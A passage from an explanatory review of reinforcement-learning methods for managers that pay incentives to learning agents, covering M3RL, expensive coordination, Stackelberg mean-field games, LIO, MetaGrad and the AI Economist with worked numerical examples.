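where z is 1 if the worker reached the goal and 0 if it did not. Every entry starts at 0, so three successes in a row raise it to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. If a worker with an entry of 1 suddenly loses the skill, the entry takes seven failures to fall below one half. The table therefore lags behind sudden changes.

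Because the table covers each bonus separately, it can help distinguish preferences from skills. A worker that delivers blue blocks for a bonus of 2 but not for 1 has the skill but needs the higher bonus. A worker that doesn't deliver for either bonus lacks the skill or wants more than the manager can offer. An entry of 0 can also mean that the manager has never tried that contract, so the table is only useful if the manager experiments.

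Earlier methods identified agents by giving a network recordings of their recent behaviour. Shu and Tian point out that a worker's past behaviour depends on what the manager asked it to do. Twenty recordings of a worker sent to collect red blocks would be little help in predicting how it handles blue ones.

A long-run table also helps little if a worker's preferences change from one episode to the next, so M3RL adds a mind tracker. This recurrent neural network takes the worker's positions, actions and contracts so far in the current episode, along with the performance history, and produces 128 numbers that represent the worker's current state of mind.

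Shu and Tian train the network partly by imitation, with the extra task of predicting the worker's next action from the worker's position, its contract and the mind tracker's numbers. They don't specify what the numbers should mean, but a worker with a contract for blue that keeps walking towards red is easier to predict if the numbers contain some trace of its preference for red. The manager never carries out the predicted actions. The prediction task only trains the network to encode useful information, and it does so at every step, even when no worker has yet reached a goal.

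To choose each worker's contract, the manager combines its information about that worker with an average over the whole team. The average has the same length for any number of workers, so one trained manager can run teams of different sizes. The manager then draws a goal and a bonus for each worker from two separate probability distributions.

### Estimating gains and costs separately

Like many reinforcement-learning systems, M3RL improves its policy by comparing the actual return with an estimate. A standard design would train a network to output this estimate, V, as a single number. Shu and Tian instead adapt a technique called successor representation, which usually predicts how often a program will visit each state. Their version predicts how often workers will reach each contracted goal and how often the manager will pay each bonus, with later events discounted. If $\Phi_g$ and $\Phi_b$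 are these expected counts, the estimate is

$$V = \sum_g v_g\,\Phi_g \;-\; \sum_b b\,\Phi_b.$$

Suppose the manager expects one team to collect five blocks worth 3 each, at a bonus of 1 for three of them and 2 for the other two. Ignoring discounting, V is 15 − 3 − 4 = 8. V is also 8 for a team that collects four blocks at a bonus of 1 each (12 − 4), even though the first team collects more and is paid more. The separate counts capture this difference, and they also let the network learn from goals that have no value in themselves.

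Such goals are common in Crafting, M3RL's other environment. Workers collect raw materials, make intermediate items from them at work stations, and then make top-level items. The manager earns 10 for each top-level item and nothing for the earlier steps, but it has to pay for those steps too. Each worker values one of the collecting goals at 1 and can make only one type of item. Suppose an item needed two materials, one intermediate item and a final crafting step. With workers that like collecting the materials, the manager would pay 1 for each material and 2 for each of the two crafting steps, a total of 6, before earning 10.

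A manager that has not yet learned the recipe pays bonuses without getting any reward in return, so it soon learns to stop paying. To prevent this, Shu and Tian begin training in Crafting with what they call loans. For a fixed number of episodes, the learning algorithm ignores the payments, so the manager can discover that the early steps eventually lead to a reward. After that, the algorithm deducts the payments from the manager's reward.

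### Exploring one worker at a time

Reinforcement learning programs usually explore by taking a random action from time to time. If a manager gave a random order with probability 0.1 at each step, a worker on a 20-step job would have only about a 12% chance of finishing without receiving one. The manager would also learn little from a random order, because it would probably replace the order before the worker could carry it out.

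M3RL instead explores separately for each worker. At the start of each episode, each worker has a 10% chance of getting a random goal, which the manager doesn't change until the episode ends. If the worker fails, the manager can rule out a lack of time as the cause. The manager can still change the bonus, so it can also learn which bonuses the worker will accept for that goal.

Ahilan and Dayan had a related problem with managers that changed their messages too often. Shu and Tian tested this directly by varying the minimum length of a contract. Short commitments worked better in Resource Collection, where a manager gains by giving a worker a new job as soon as it finishes the last. Crafting needed longer commitments because a worker may have to wait for others before it can show what it can do. The main experiments used a minimum of 1 step in Resource Collection and 10 in Crafting.

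### Results with new teams and changing skills

Shu and Tian trained each manager on a population of 40 workers, drawing 4 at random for each episode of Resource Collection and 8 for Crafting. They tested the managers with workers from a new population. Resource Collection had ten blocks of four types and came in three versions. In the easiest, each worker could dig up to three types, including its favourite. In the second, it could dig up only one type, which might not be its favourite. The hardest version kept this restriction and gave every worker a new random preference in each episode.

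Averaged over five runs, the full system learned faster and reached higher final performance than every alternative in all of these settings. Its final performance was close to that of a manager given each worker's true skills and preferences, so having to infer them made little difference by the end of training. One alternative treated each worker as a separate bandit problem, in which every combination of goal and bonus was an option with an unknown average payoff. This method cannot account for what the rest of the team is doing.

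Shu and Tian also removed the components one at a time. Each removal hurt performance more in the harder settings, particularly Resource Collection with changing preferences and Crafting. In Crafting, the separate estimates and the imitation task mattered most, and without them the network got almost no training signal. Replacing the performance history with recordings of the last 20 episodes hurt performance most. That version learned extremely slowly in Resource Collection and learned nothing in Crafting.

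In one of two experiments on how the manager handled change, many workers' skills changed abruptly every 100,000 episodes during training, and the manager was not told when or for whom. Some of the changes made new types of blocks available or forced the team to craft a different top-level item. The manager recovered from these large changes faster and earned higher rewards when it explored one worker at a time than when it explored at random steps.

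In the other test, Shu and Tian took trained managers and replaced 75% of the team after every 2,000 episodes (three of four workers in Resource Collection and six of eight in Crafting). Managers using the two exploration methods had earned similar rewards in training. When teams kept changing, only the manager that explored by worker adapted quickly to each new team, and the other never reached a comparable reward. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the manager learned how to assess workers rather than the habits of a particular 40 workers.

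The trained managers could also handle teams of other sizes. Rewards rose with the number of workers and then levelled off. When Shu and Tian added walls that were absent in training, performance fell most in the version with changing preferences. In that version, the manager could infer where a worker was going only from its path, and a path around a wall reveals less about the destination.

### How realistic the workers are

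Nearly all of these workers were simple hand-written programs. Each took the shortest path to the nearest suitable location that no other worker was using, and its "skill" was just whether its collect or craft action had any effect. Such a program's goal was clear within a few steps, which made the mind tracker's task much easier. The workers did not anticipate one another or bargain with the manager. They sometimes got in each other's way, but each worker's reward depended only on its own state and contract.

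Shu and Tian relaxed the usual assumption that workers are fully rational by replacing a proportion of each worker's actions with random ones, then trained a manager with these workers. With up to about 20% random actions, performance was close to the original. Beyond that it fell further, and in Crafting very erratic workers might not finish any top-level item in time. Because the manager trained with erratic workers, the experiment measures how well it can learn to manage them, not how well a manager used to reliable workers would cope if they became erratic.

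In an appendix experiment, Shu and Tian used reinforcement learning to train 40 workers for Resource Collection, ten for each type of block. During training, the workers received randomly chosen bonuses that stood in for a future manager's offers. Shu and Tian found these workers less predictable and less rational than the hand-written ones. The manager took longer to learn to manage them but gradually reached a comparable reward.

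That result is encouraging, but the workers had finished learning before they encountered the manager. Its contracts could change what they did but not how they learned, so the manager did not face the non-stationarity that its bonuses would cause among workers that were still learning.

### Learning followers and delayed effects

*Learning Expensive Coordination* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2020) takes up the harder problem of coordinating self-interested workers by paying them bonuses. The paper calls the manager the leader and the workers followers, and it describes coordination as "expensive" because the leader has to pay for it. Its examples of followers are the employees of a company and the clubs in a sports league. Both the leader and the followers are reinforcement learners.

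They identify two main difficulties. A bonus has long-term effects, so the leader has to predict how followers will respond before it knows whether an offer was good. The followers also affect one another, which makes training hard to stabilise, especially while the leader's policy is changing.

Shi and colleagues deal with the delay by modelling the leader's choices as a semi-Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, every decision lasts one step. In a semi-Markov process, a decision can last any number of steps, and its value includes the time it takes. If a decision brings a gain G at the end of k steps and leads to a situation worth V, it is worth

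$$\gamma^{k}\,(G + V).$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the leader wants one block worth 3. A nearby follower would fetch it in 3 steps for a bonus of 2, and a more distant one would fetch it in 8 steps for a bonus of 1. Counting only this block, the distant follower is the better choice, at 2 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.86 against 1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. But if the leader cannot start its next job, which is worth another 5, until the block arrives, paying the larger bonus to the nearby follower is better, at 6 × 0.9³ ≈ 4.37 against 7 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 3.01.

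Treating an offer as a single long decision also makes learning easier. A policy gradient, the usual method for training such a leader, raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected. If the leader chooses at every step, an eight-step job involves eight choices, most of which only repeat the first, and the algorithm must identify which of them led to the outcome. Shi and colleagues follow the semi-Markov model and use an event-based policy gradient to learn the leader's long-term policy.

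They add two network modules that predict the followers' behaviour, so that the leader can respond to it accurately. One covers the followers in general, and the other uses attention specific to each follower. Attention is a common neural-network technique that gives different inputs different learned weights. It can give more weight to the few workers that matter to a decision, whereas M3RL takes a plain average over the team.

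The system also changes how the leader builds a contract. Jang, Klabjan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multiple Coordinated Agents under Directed Acyclic Graph Constraints*, describe a module that chooses the goal and the bonus in sequence, because the right bonus depends on the goal. M3RL draws the two separately. Suppose its manager is still undecided about the worker in the earlier example, and is equally likely to choose red or blue and equally likely to offer a bonus of 1 or 2. A quarter of its offers then pay 2 for red, which wastes 1, and another quarter pay 1 for blue, which may not be enough. A manager that chose the goal first could avoid both errors from the start. The problem shrinks as M3RL's manager becomes more certain of its choices.

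Action abstraction also speeds up the followers' training by letting them choose between fewer, broader options instead of individual movements. The five basic actions of Resource Collection allow almost ten million ten-step sequences, but a follower that only decides which type of block to pursue has four options. When followers adapt quickly, the leader can more easily learn how its bonuses affect them.

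### M3RL and its successor compared

Shi and colleagues report that their expensive-coordination method "outperforms the state-of-the-art methods dramatically" in resource collection, navigation and a predator-prey game. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) later compared it with M3RL in *Transition-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Stackelberg Mean-Field Games* and found almost no difference. Three of these four researchers had also worked on the expensive-coordination method, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

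Li and colleagues study a leader with a very large number of identical followers. Their main example is a ride-hailing platform that tries to spread drivers across a city. The platform sets service charges in districts with too many drivers to maximize the share of orders that drivers answer. These incentives reduce a driver's reward, so the platform does not pay for them as M3RL's manager pays for its bonuses.

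The table shows the share of orders answered in a simulation based on Manhattan taxi trips, with standard deviations over five runs. Li and colleagues tested each leader by fixing its policy and retraining the drivers, so a leader could not score well just because its policy suited one set of trained drivers.

| Drivers | No incentives | M3RL | Expensive coordination | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
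| 300 | 0.76 ± 0.00 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.81 ± 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.01 |
| 800 | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.82 ± 0.00 | not run | not run | 0.94 ± 0.00 |

Every kind of learned incentive helped, but M3RL and the expensive-coordination method never differed by more than 0.03, which is within the variation between runs of M3RL. The two results may both be right, because the drivers in this test are identical, which leaves little for either system's predictive modules to learn, and the groups are far larger than the small teams both systems were built for. The comparison suggests that the later method's advantage depends on the setting.

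Up to 1,000 drivers, the new method is not clearly better than M3RL either. Its advantage is speed. Li and colleagues did not run the older systems on larger groups because they took too long, since the leader's problem grows exponentially with the number of followers when it treats each one individually. The new method only keeps track of what share of the drivers is in each district. If $m_t(l)$ is the share in district l at step t, the share in district k one step later is

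$$m_{t+1}(k) = \sum_{l}\sum_{a} m_t(l)\,\pi(a \mid l)\,P(k \mid l, a),$$

where π is the drivers' common policy for choosing a move a, and P is the probability that the move takes them to k. The method first learns P from observed trips. It then uses the formula to generate further training data without simulating any individual driver, so its cost depends on the number of districts and not on the number of drivers.

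This approach also avoids a problem in Ahilan and Dayan's small coordination game, where a weak incentive left two stable outcomes. Li and colleagues assume that drivers earn less in a district as it becomes more crowded. Under this assumption and a related condition on the drivers' rewards, each policy of the leader leads to exactly one equilibrium among the drivers. In training, however, different starting points for the leader's policy could produce very different results, so the researchers had to add further constraints on the policy to make training more stable. The table's figures for the new method come from this constrained version.

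### Bonuses when tasks depend on one another

In Crafting, M3RL's manager had to learn which steps led to a top-level item. In many workplaces the order is known in advance. A factory, for example, has to package a chip before testing the finished product. Jang and colleagues represent such an order as a directed acyclic graph, a set of tasks joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one task to another means actions in the first affect the state of the second. Only the final tasks earn a reward, so the followers responsible for earlier ones get no direct feedback on whether their work was useful.

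Jang and colleagues criticize earlier leader-follower systems for assuming similar followers. That is not quite fair to M3RL, whose workers differ in both skills and preferences. Jang and colleagues' more important criticism is that none of these systems could use a known graph.

Their solution passes some of the final reward back along the arrows. If final task k earns a reward $r_k$, follower i receives a share $f_{ik}$ of it. The shares for each final task must not add up to more than 1. Suppose packaging leads to testing, and a tested chip earns a reward of 10. With shares of 0.4 and 0.5, the packaging follower receives 4 and the testing follower receives 5.

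Jang and colleagues prove that, as long as the final tasks' rewards are never negative, the total value of these "synthetic" rewards cannot exceed the value of the team's actual rewards. The team's real performance must therefore be at least as high as the total the followers reach in training. This guarantee does little to ensure that the shares are sensible, because giving everyone a share of zero also satisfies the condition and guarantees a minimum of only zero.

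Since nobody knows each follower's true contribution, another learned component decides the bonuses. After each fixed period, it sets the total bonus to the average team reward per period in earlier episodes, multiplied by a number q between 0 and 1. It divides this total among the followers in charge of the final tasks, then passes part of each amount back to the followers whose work came before. Tying the total to past rewards lets the bonuses grow as the team improves, since an amount that motivates beginners may later be too small. It also means that the proof doesn't strictly apply to the algorithm, because after a good run of episodes, the bonus in a bad period could be larger than the reward the team had just earned.

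A separate leader sends each follower a goal at the start of every period. As in HiMPo, the goals are lists of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. The leader and the component that sets the bonuses both receive the team reward.

Jang and colleagues tested the system in four environments, including a scheduling problem from one of Intel's packaging and test factories, and it did better than methods that ignored the graph. However, the leader loses no reward when it gives followers a bonus, and the followers have no competing preferences for the bonus to outweigh. The leader can therefore spread bonuses along the whole chain freely, whereas a manager in Crafting can go into debt by paying for materials that never become a finished item. This makes the method closer to a feudal hierarchy with well-placed rewards than to a contract with workers who have to be persuaded.

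### Learning the response before setting the incentive

*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) also predicts how agents will respond, but for agents built on large language models. It first trains a model of the follower (the agent) to imitate example responses from experts or simple rules. A second network learns to distinguish the model's responses from the examples, while the model learns to make them indistinguishable. The model takes the leader's incentive as an input, so it can predict how the agent's resource use would change under a different incentive, rather than only its average behaviour.

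The leader then learns its policy against this model. M3RL also predicts its workers' actions by imitation, but it uses the prediction only to improve its representation of each worker, and the manager's gains during training come from the workers themselves. A leader that trains against a model can try many incentives without involving real workers, but it may learn to exploit the model's errors. In the red-and-blue example, if the data contained only offers of 2 for blue, the model might wrongly predict that the worker would also accept 1. The leader would then learn to offer 1, since that appears to double its gain, and would discover the mistake only when a real worker went after red.

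## Incentives for agents that are still learning

A learning agent cannot respond to a new payment until it has tried the paid action, received the payment and adjusted its policy. A payment made now therefore changes what the agent does in later episodes, and the principal has to connect that change to the earlier payment. Shu and Tian's manager never faced this delay because none of its workers was still learning.

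*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game called Escape Room. In the simplest version, a player earns a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other player pulls a lever, which reduces that player's reward by 1. Suppose the first player can reward the second for pulling the lever, with the amount deducted from its own return. Reinforcement learning normally improves an agent's return within a single episode. During the episode in which the first player gives the reward, the second has not yet learned from it, so it is no more likely to pull the lever than before. Within that episode, giving the reward only lowers the first player's return, so the first player learns to stop.

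A principal trained this way can still succeed by luck. If an earlier incentive changed the agents' behaviour, the principal may happen to offer the same incentive again in the episode when the benefit arrives, and the algorithm then credits the right choice. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) consider this the only conceivable way for such a principal to learn.

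Researchers have tried three main ways to handle agents that are still learning. They train the principal and agents together while limiting sudden changes, let the agents adapt before scoring the principal, or calculate how an incentive will change the agents' next update.

### Training everyone at once

Stephan Zheng and colleagues introduced the AI Economist in 2020 to design taxes for a simulated economy. Agents with different skills collect stone and wood on a grid, trade them in a market and build houses for coins. Their utility rises with coins and falls with labour. A planner sets the taxes, and the planner and the agents learn at the same time by ordinary reinforcement learning.

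In the version that Yang and colleagues used, an episode has 100 steps and ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. With rates of 50% on the first 10 coins and 20% on the next bracket, an agent that earns 20 coins pays 5 + 2 = 7. The system then divides all the tax equally among the agents. The planner's reward is the total number of coins (productivity) multiplied by equality, which runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount. A tax that raises equality from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore increases the reward only if it reduces the total by less than a sixth.

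Adding a learning planner makes each agent's environment even less stable. Zheng and colleagues responded with a curriculum, a training schedule that starts with an easier problem. In the first phase, the agents learn to earn income in a free market before the planner can tax them. The planner enters in the second phase with a gradually rising cap on its tax rates, a technique called tax annealing. In Yang and colleagues' version, the cap rose from 10% to 100% over the first 8,000 episodes. An untrained planner chooses rates more or less at random, and the cap prevents it from suddenly taking most of what the agents earn.

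The schedule softens the changes, but the planner still learns from the current episode's result. This may be good enough for taxes, because agents can earn something at any tax rate and the planner's reward therefore follows their behaviour with a short delay. But in Escape Room, a payment below 1 never makes pulling the lever worthwhile, so the principal gets no sign that a larger payment would.

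In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) object on theoretical grounds that the AI Economist updates its planner without first training its agents to a best response. Training is therefore not guaranteed to end in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the principal commits to a policy and the agents respond as well as they can.

### Scoring the leader after the followers adapt

The second remedy is to delay the principal's reward. Brero, Eden and colleagues (2024) use it in *Stackelberg POMDP* to train a leader whose followers are learning. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part includes what the followers have learned so far.

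Each training episode for the leader has two phases. In the response phase, the leader and followers play the game E times while the followers keep learning, and the leader receives no reward. In the reward phase, they play once more with the followers' final policies, and the leader receives its reward. If one game lasts T steps, the episode lasts (E + 1)T steps. The leader's early choices and their eventual effect now fall within the same episode, so an ordinary algorithm can connect them.

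Brero and colleagues prove that the best policy for this longer problem also solves the leader's original problem, provided that the leader can use only the information it would have in the game itself, so its policy cannot depend on which phase it is in. Gerstgrasser and Parkes tested what happens when it can, using the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The leader learned to play tit-for-tat, copying the follower's previous move, while the follower worked out its response, and then to always defect once scoring began. It earned more than a leader that kept the same policy in both phases, but only because the follower had responded to a policy that the leader then abandoned.

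In Brero and colleagues' experiments, each follower keeps a weight for every action and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. After each play, the follower multiplies each weight by $(1+\varepsilon)^r$, where r is the reward its action would have earned and ε sets the speed of learning. This makes the follower a no-regret learner, whose average reward approaches that of the best single action in hindsight.

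In Brero and colleagues' simplest test, one follower wants one of three items and sends the leader one of three messages. The leader then chooses an item, and both earn 1 if it is the right one. The messages have no fixed meaning, so the two have to develop a code. Over 25 runs, the full method quickly learned to allocate the right item every time. Without the response phase, the leader chose correctly only about 80% of the time. Accuracy also fell to about 80% when they kept the response phase but hid the follower's internal state from the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. However, hiding that state improved the results when there was no response phase, so the drop from removing the response phase does not measure the value of that phase alone.

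In a harder test, the leader sells one item to two buyers, each with a private value for it. The buyers first send messages, and the leader then visits them in turn and names a price. The leader tries to get the item to the buyer who values it most. With two messages and three or four possible values, all 25 runs found an optimal rule. With five values, only one run did, although the average loss of welfare was below 1%.

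### Why the leader has to see the response

Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that two standard methods, Q-learning and policy gradient, can fail when the leader is trained without a response phase, against followers that immediately play their best response.

The counterexample is a modified prisoner's dilemma. The leader earns 0 in a round if both players cooperate. If the follower defects, the leader earns −2 by cooperating and −3 by defecting. The leader's best policy is tit-for-tat, because the prospect of retaliation keeps the follower cooperating. But a follower that immediately best-responds to tit-for-tat never defects, so the leader never practises retaliating. It encounters defection only when it follows another policy, and in those rounds it earns more by cooperating. It therefore learns to cooperate after a defection, which removes the threat. The follower then always defects, and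 the leader gets −2 per round instead of 0.

With a visible response phase, the leader retaliates while the follower is still learning, and a cooperative, rewarded game comes later in the same episode, so the algorithm can credit the retaliation for the later reward. Evolutionary methods avoid this credit-assignment problem by scoring whole policies instead of individual actions. The equilibrium depends on a threat that the leader would rather not carry out, so subgame-perfect contracts exclude it.

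Long response phases slow down training. Brero and colleagues used 300 plays in their pricing experiments and identify the resulting scarcity of rewards as the main obstacle to larger problems. Gerstgrasser and Parkes reduce the delay by training the follower in advance against many random leader policies. The follower receives the leader's answers to a fixed list of questions, such as what it does after the other player defects, and learns to best-respond to any policy the answers describe. When the leader changes its policy, the follower needs new answers but no further training.

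In tests on 12 two-player games, each repeated for ten rounds, this method reached nearly the best possible reward in about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. With followers that learned from scratch by Q-learning, the leader needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still far from the best reward after 2 million. The method suits these games because a handful of answers describes the leader's whole policy. A leader that responds to thousands of situations would be much harder to summarise.

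Gerstgrasser and Parkes also applied the method to a modified version of the video game *Space Invaders*. One player receives bullets and can sell them to the other. A hit is worth 0.1 to the seller and 1 to the buyer, so both can gain from a sale. The seller learned to charge a high price when it was the leader, and the buyer learned to accept only a low price when it was the leader. In both cases, the leader took most of the gains from trade, which shows the advantage of committing first.

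### Rewarding the leader too early

Some systems count the leader's reward both while the followers are learning and afterward. This can make the leader choose an incentive that works quickly over one that would eventually work better.

Suppose a leader earns nothing until its followers have learned to respond to its incentive. They learn to respond to incentive A in 10 episodes, after which the leader earns 1 per episode. Incentive B takes them 80 episodes, after which the leader earns 2 per episode. Over 100 episodes, the leader earns 90 with A and 40 with B. A leader scored on the total therefore chooses A, although B earns twice as much per episode once the followers have adapted. B earns more in total only if the scoring covers more than 150 episodes.

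Gerstgrasser and Parkes produced this error in a game where two people choose between two restaurants. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather eat together than alone. The follower received only a very small reward at the leader's favourite, so it was slow to learn to go there. A leader rewarded only after the follower had learned found the right choice, but one rewarded during the learning did not reliably find it. When the second leader was also penalized for each mismatch, it could consistently settle on the wrong restaurant.

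Another shortcut is to let the follower keep what it has learned each time the leader's policy changes. In the restaurant game, this could leave both players stuck at the follower's favourite restaurant. It also makes the leader's problem non-stationary, because the same leader policy can get different responses depending on what the follower learned earlier.

Counting early rewards is sometimes reasonable. If people would take years to understand a new tax, the government may care about what happens during those years. Gerstgrasser and Parkes accept total reward as a valid objective in such cases, but maximizing it is a different problem from finding a Stackelberg equilibrium.

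### Differentiating through an agent's update

The third remedy is to adjust the incentives while the agents are still learning. If the principal knows how an agent updates its policy, it can calculate how a small change in the incentive would change the update, and how the updated policy would affect the principal's return. Yang's 2020 paper applies this idea to agents that reward one another, in a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). The 2022 paper applies it to a central designer, in a method called MetaGrad.

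Let θ be the numbers that define an agent's policy π, and let η be the numbers that define the rule for incentives. The agent plays an episode, seeing observation $o_t$ and taking action $a_t$ at step t. Its return from that step onwards, including incentives, is $G_t(\eta)$. A basic policy-gradient update is

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \beta \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, G_t(\eta),$$

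where β is the agent's learning rate. The gradient of log π gives the direction in which θ has to move to make the action more likely. Actions with high returns therefore become more likely, and the incentive influences this process through $G_t$.

The agents then play a new episode with their updated policies. Let J be the principal's return in that episode, and let L be what it spent on incentives in the earlier one. J depends on η only through the updated policy, so the chain rule gives

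$$\nabla_\eta (J - L) = \left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta} J \;-\; \nabla_\eta L.$$

Differentiating the agent's update gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial \eta} = \beta \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, \big(\nabla_\eta G_t(\eta)\big)^{\!\top}.$$

This matrix describes how the incentive changes what the agent learns. The vector $\nabla_{\hat\theta} J$ describes how a change in the agent's policy affects the principal. It is itself an ordinary policy gradient, except that it combines the agent's actions with the principal's rewards:

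$$\nabla_{\hat\theta} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\hat\theta} \log \pi_{\hat\theta}(a \mid o)\, Q^{p}(s, \mathbf{a})\big].$$

Here $Q^p$ is the principal's expected return after the agents take the joint action **a** in state s. The principal estimates this expectation from the new episode. With several agents, it calculates the product for each and adds the results.

In LIO, every player gives incentives to the other players and receives incentives from them. Each player's J is its own reward from the environment, and the player sums the effects of its incentives on all the others. In MetaGrad, J is the designer's measure of social welfare, and the sum covers all the agents. MetaGrad also uses a variant of the policy gradient that limits how far each update can move the incentive rule.

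Both methods let the agents learn from an incentive, then test it on a new episode that the agents play afterwards. In a comparison version of LIO, Yang and colleagues used the same episode for learning and testing. The player giving the incentives then earned less, and it gave out more reward than it needed to.

### One update by hand

The calculation becomes simple for a lever-puller with two actions. It pulls the lever with probability p, which costs it 1 and brings it a payment u. Otherwise it does nothing and earns 0. Its expected reward is p(u − 1), which changes at a rate of u − 1 as p rises. An appendix to the LIO paper analyses agents that adjust this probability directly. Following the same approach, the agent's update is

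$$\hat p = p + \beta(u - 1).$$

Suppose the other player always leaves when the door opens. A pull then brings that player 10 and costs the lever-puller 1, so it is worth 9 to a principal that cares about both. The principal's objective is 9p̂ − pu, the benefit in the new episode minus the expected payment in the earlier one. As u rises, the objective changes at a rate of

$$9\beta - p.$$

Let p = 0.2, u = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The payment doesn't cover the cost of pulling, so the agent's update lowers p to 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The principal's gradient is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an update with a step size of 1 raises u to 1.2. The payment now exceeds the cost of pulling, and the agent's next update raises p from 0.15 to 0.17.

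A principal that looked only at the current episode would calculate 9p − pu, with p fixed. The gradient with respect to u would be −0.2, so the principal would cut the payment from 0.5 to 0.3 and keep cutting it towards zero. The two principals have the same data and goal, but they change the payment in opposite directions because only one takes the agent's learning into account.

The example also shows a weakness in the method, which counts only the benefits in the next episode. If the agent learns ten times more slowly, with β = 0.01, the principal's gradient is 0.09 − 0.2 = −0.11, and it too cuts the payment, even though a higher p would bring benefits over many future episodes. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem with LIO. Giving the cost too much weight drove incentives to zero before the agents could learn their benefits. In Escape Room, they trained the cost part with a learning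 rate ten times lower than the rest. In another game, Cleanup, they multiplied the cost by 0.0001. They suggest that differentiating through several consecutive updates would capture long-term effects better.

The LIO paper also proves that two LIO players converge to mutual cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The proof uses exact gradients and leaves out the cost of incentives, so it avoids the problem that had to be handled carefully in the experiments.

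### Escape Room

The full game has n agents, and m of them must pull the lever for the others to leave. Each agent can move between a starting position, the lever and the door. An episode ends when someone leaves or after five steps. A central designer can add an incentive of between 0 and 2 to an agent's reward.

The designer wants the highest total reward for the agents, minus what it pays them. In the best outcome, n − m agents leave and earn 10 each, while m agents pull the lever and lose 1 each. The designer has to pay each lever-puller slightly more than 1 to make pulling worthwhile. If e is this small margin, the designer's optimum is

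$$10(n-m) - m - m(1+e).$$

The formula counts payments as a loss to the designer but not as a gain to the agents. If it counted both, the loss and gain would cancel out. Each lever-puller ends up with only e.

| Agents | Lever-pullers | Door rewards | Cost of pulling | Payments | Designer's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | just over 1 | just under 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 2 | just over 2 | just under 26 |
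| 10 | 5 | 50 | 5 | just over 5 | just under 40 |

Yang and colleagues ran each method eight times. MetaGrad reached about 26 with five agents and about 40 with ten. In the two-agent game, it gave the lever-puller an incentive of slightly more than 1 in most episodes and learned to give the other agent nothing. The main alternative was a designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning at the same time as the agents, as in the AI Economist. It failed with continuous incentives and with three menus of fixed incentives. Only one of its eight runs succeeded, and that run had the same random seed that was used to tune the method.

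LIO has no central designer, so any player can pay any other. Yang and colleagues ran it 20 times with two players and 20 times with three, two of whom had to pull the lever. The players' total reward came close to the best possible value, which is 9 for two players and 8 for three. The two-player value is 9 instead of just under 8 because LIO's total does not deduct payments. Players who could not pay each other stayed where they were or went straight to the door, and their total was negative. When ordinary reinforcement learning treated payment as just another action, the players sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely between runs.

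A further experiment gave one player the door and the other the lever, so that only the first had a reason to pay. LIO again came close to 9, but the lever-puller's average reward was below zero. It had learned from early payments to pull the lever, and as its exploration declined, it rarely tried anything else. It therefore kept pulling even when the payment no longer covered the cost, whereas a best-responding agent would have stopped. LIO's success depended partly on the agent's slow learning, a weakness that a principal can also exploit in no-regret learners.

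### Cleanup

Cleanup is a sequential social dilemma, a game over many steps in which agents that each pursue their own reward all end up worse off. Each agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. Waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples. Any agent can clear the waste with a cleaning beam, but it must go to the river to do so, leaving the apples to the others. Both of Yang's papers use small maps with two agents that see the game as an image.

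Over five runs on each of two maps, LIO agents collected far more apples than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, whether or not those agents could reward each other. They also did better than agents with a built-in penalty for inequality. Their total approached that of a single program trained to control both agents. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The agents without learned incentives also cleaned at times, but then competed for the apples.

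Yang and colleagues tested which actions the apple collector rewarded by pairing it with simple hand-written partners. At several points in training, it rewarded a partner that cleared waste much more than one that fired the beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. By then, the partner it trained with almost always cleaned successfully, so it encountered few failures in training. The leader that never practised retaliation had a similar problem. Once an incentive works, the principal stops encountering the behaviour it is supposed to discourage, and its response to that behaviour can deteriorate.

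MetaGrad produced a similar division of labour over ten runs on the smaller map. With a designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents cleaned occasionally, competed for any apples that appeared and ended with low welfare.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

Yang and colleagues also compared MetaGrad with their own version of the AI Economist's method and with fixed US federal tax rates. They ran each method four times for 200,000 episodes. Without the curriculum, MetaGrad achieved the highest welfare. Compared with the federal system, it taxed the lowest bracket much more heavily and the next one less, and the highest earners did not face especially high rates. Equality was lower than under the federal rates, but agents traded and built more. The less skilled agents had higher incomes than under the federal system, both before and after redistribution.

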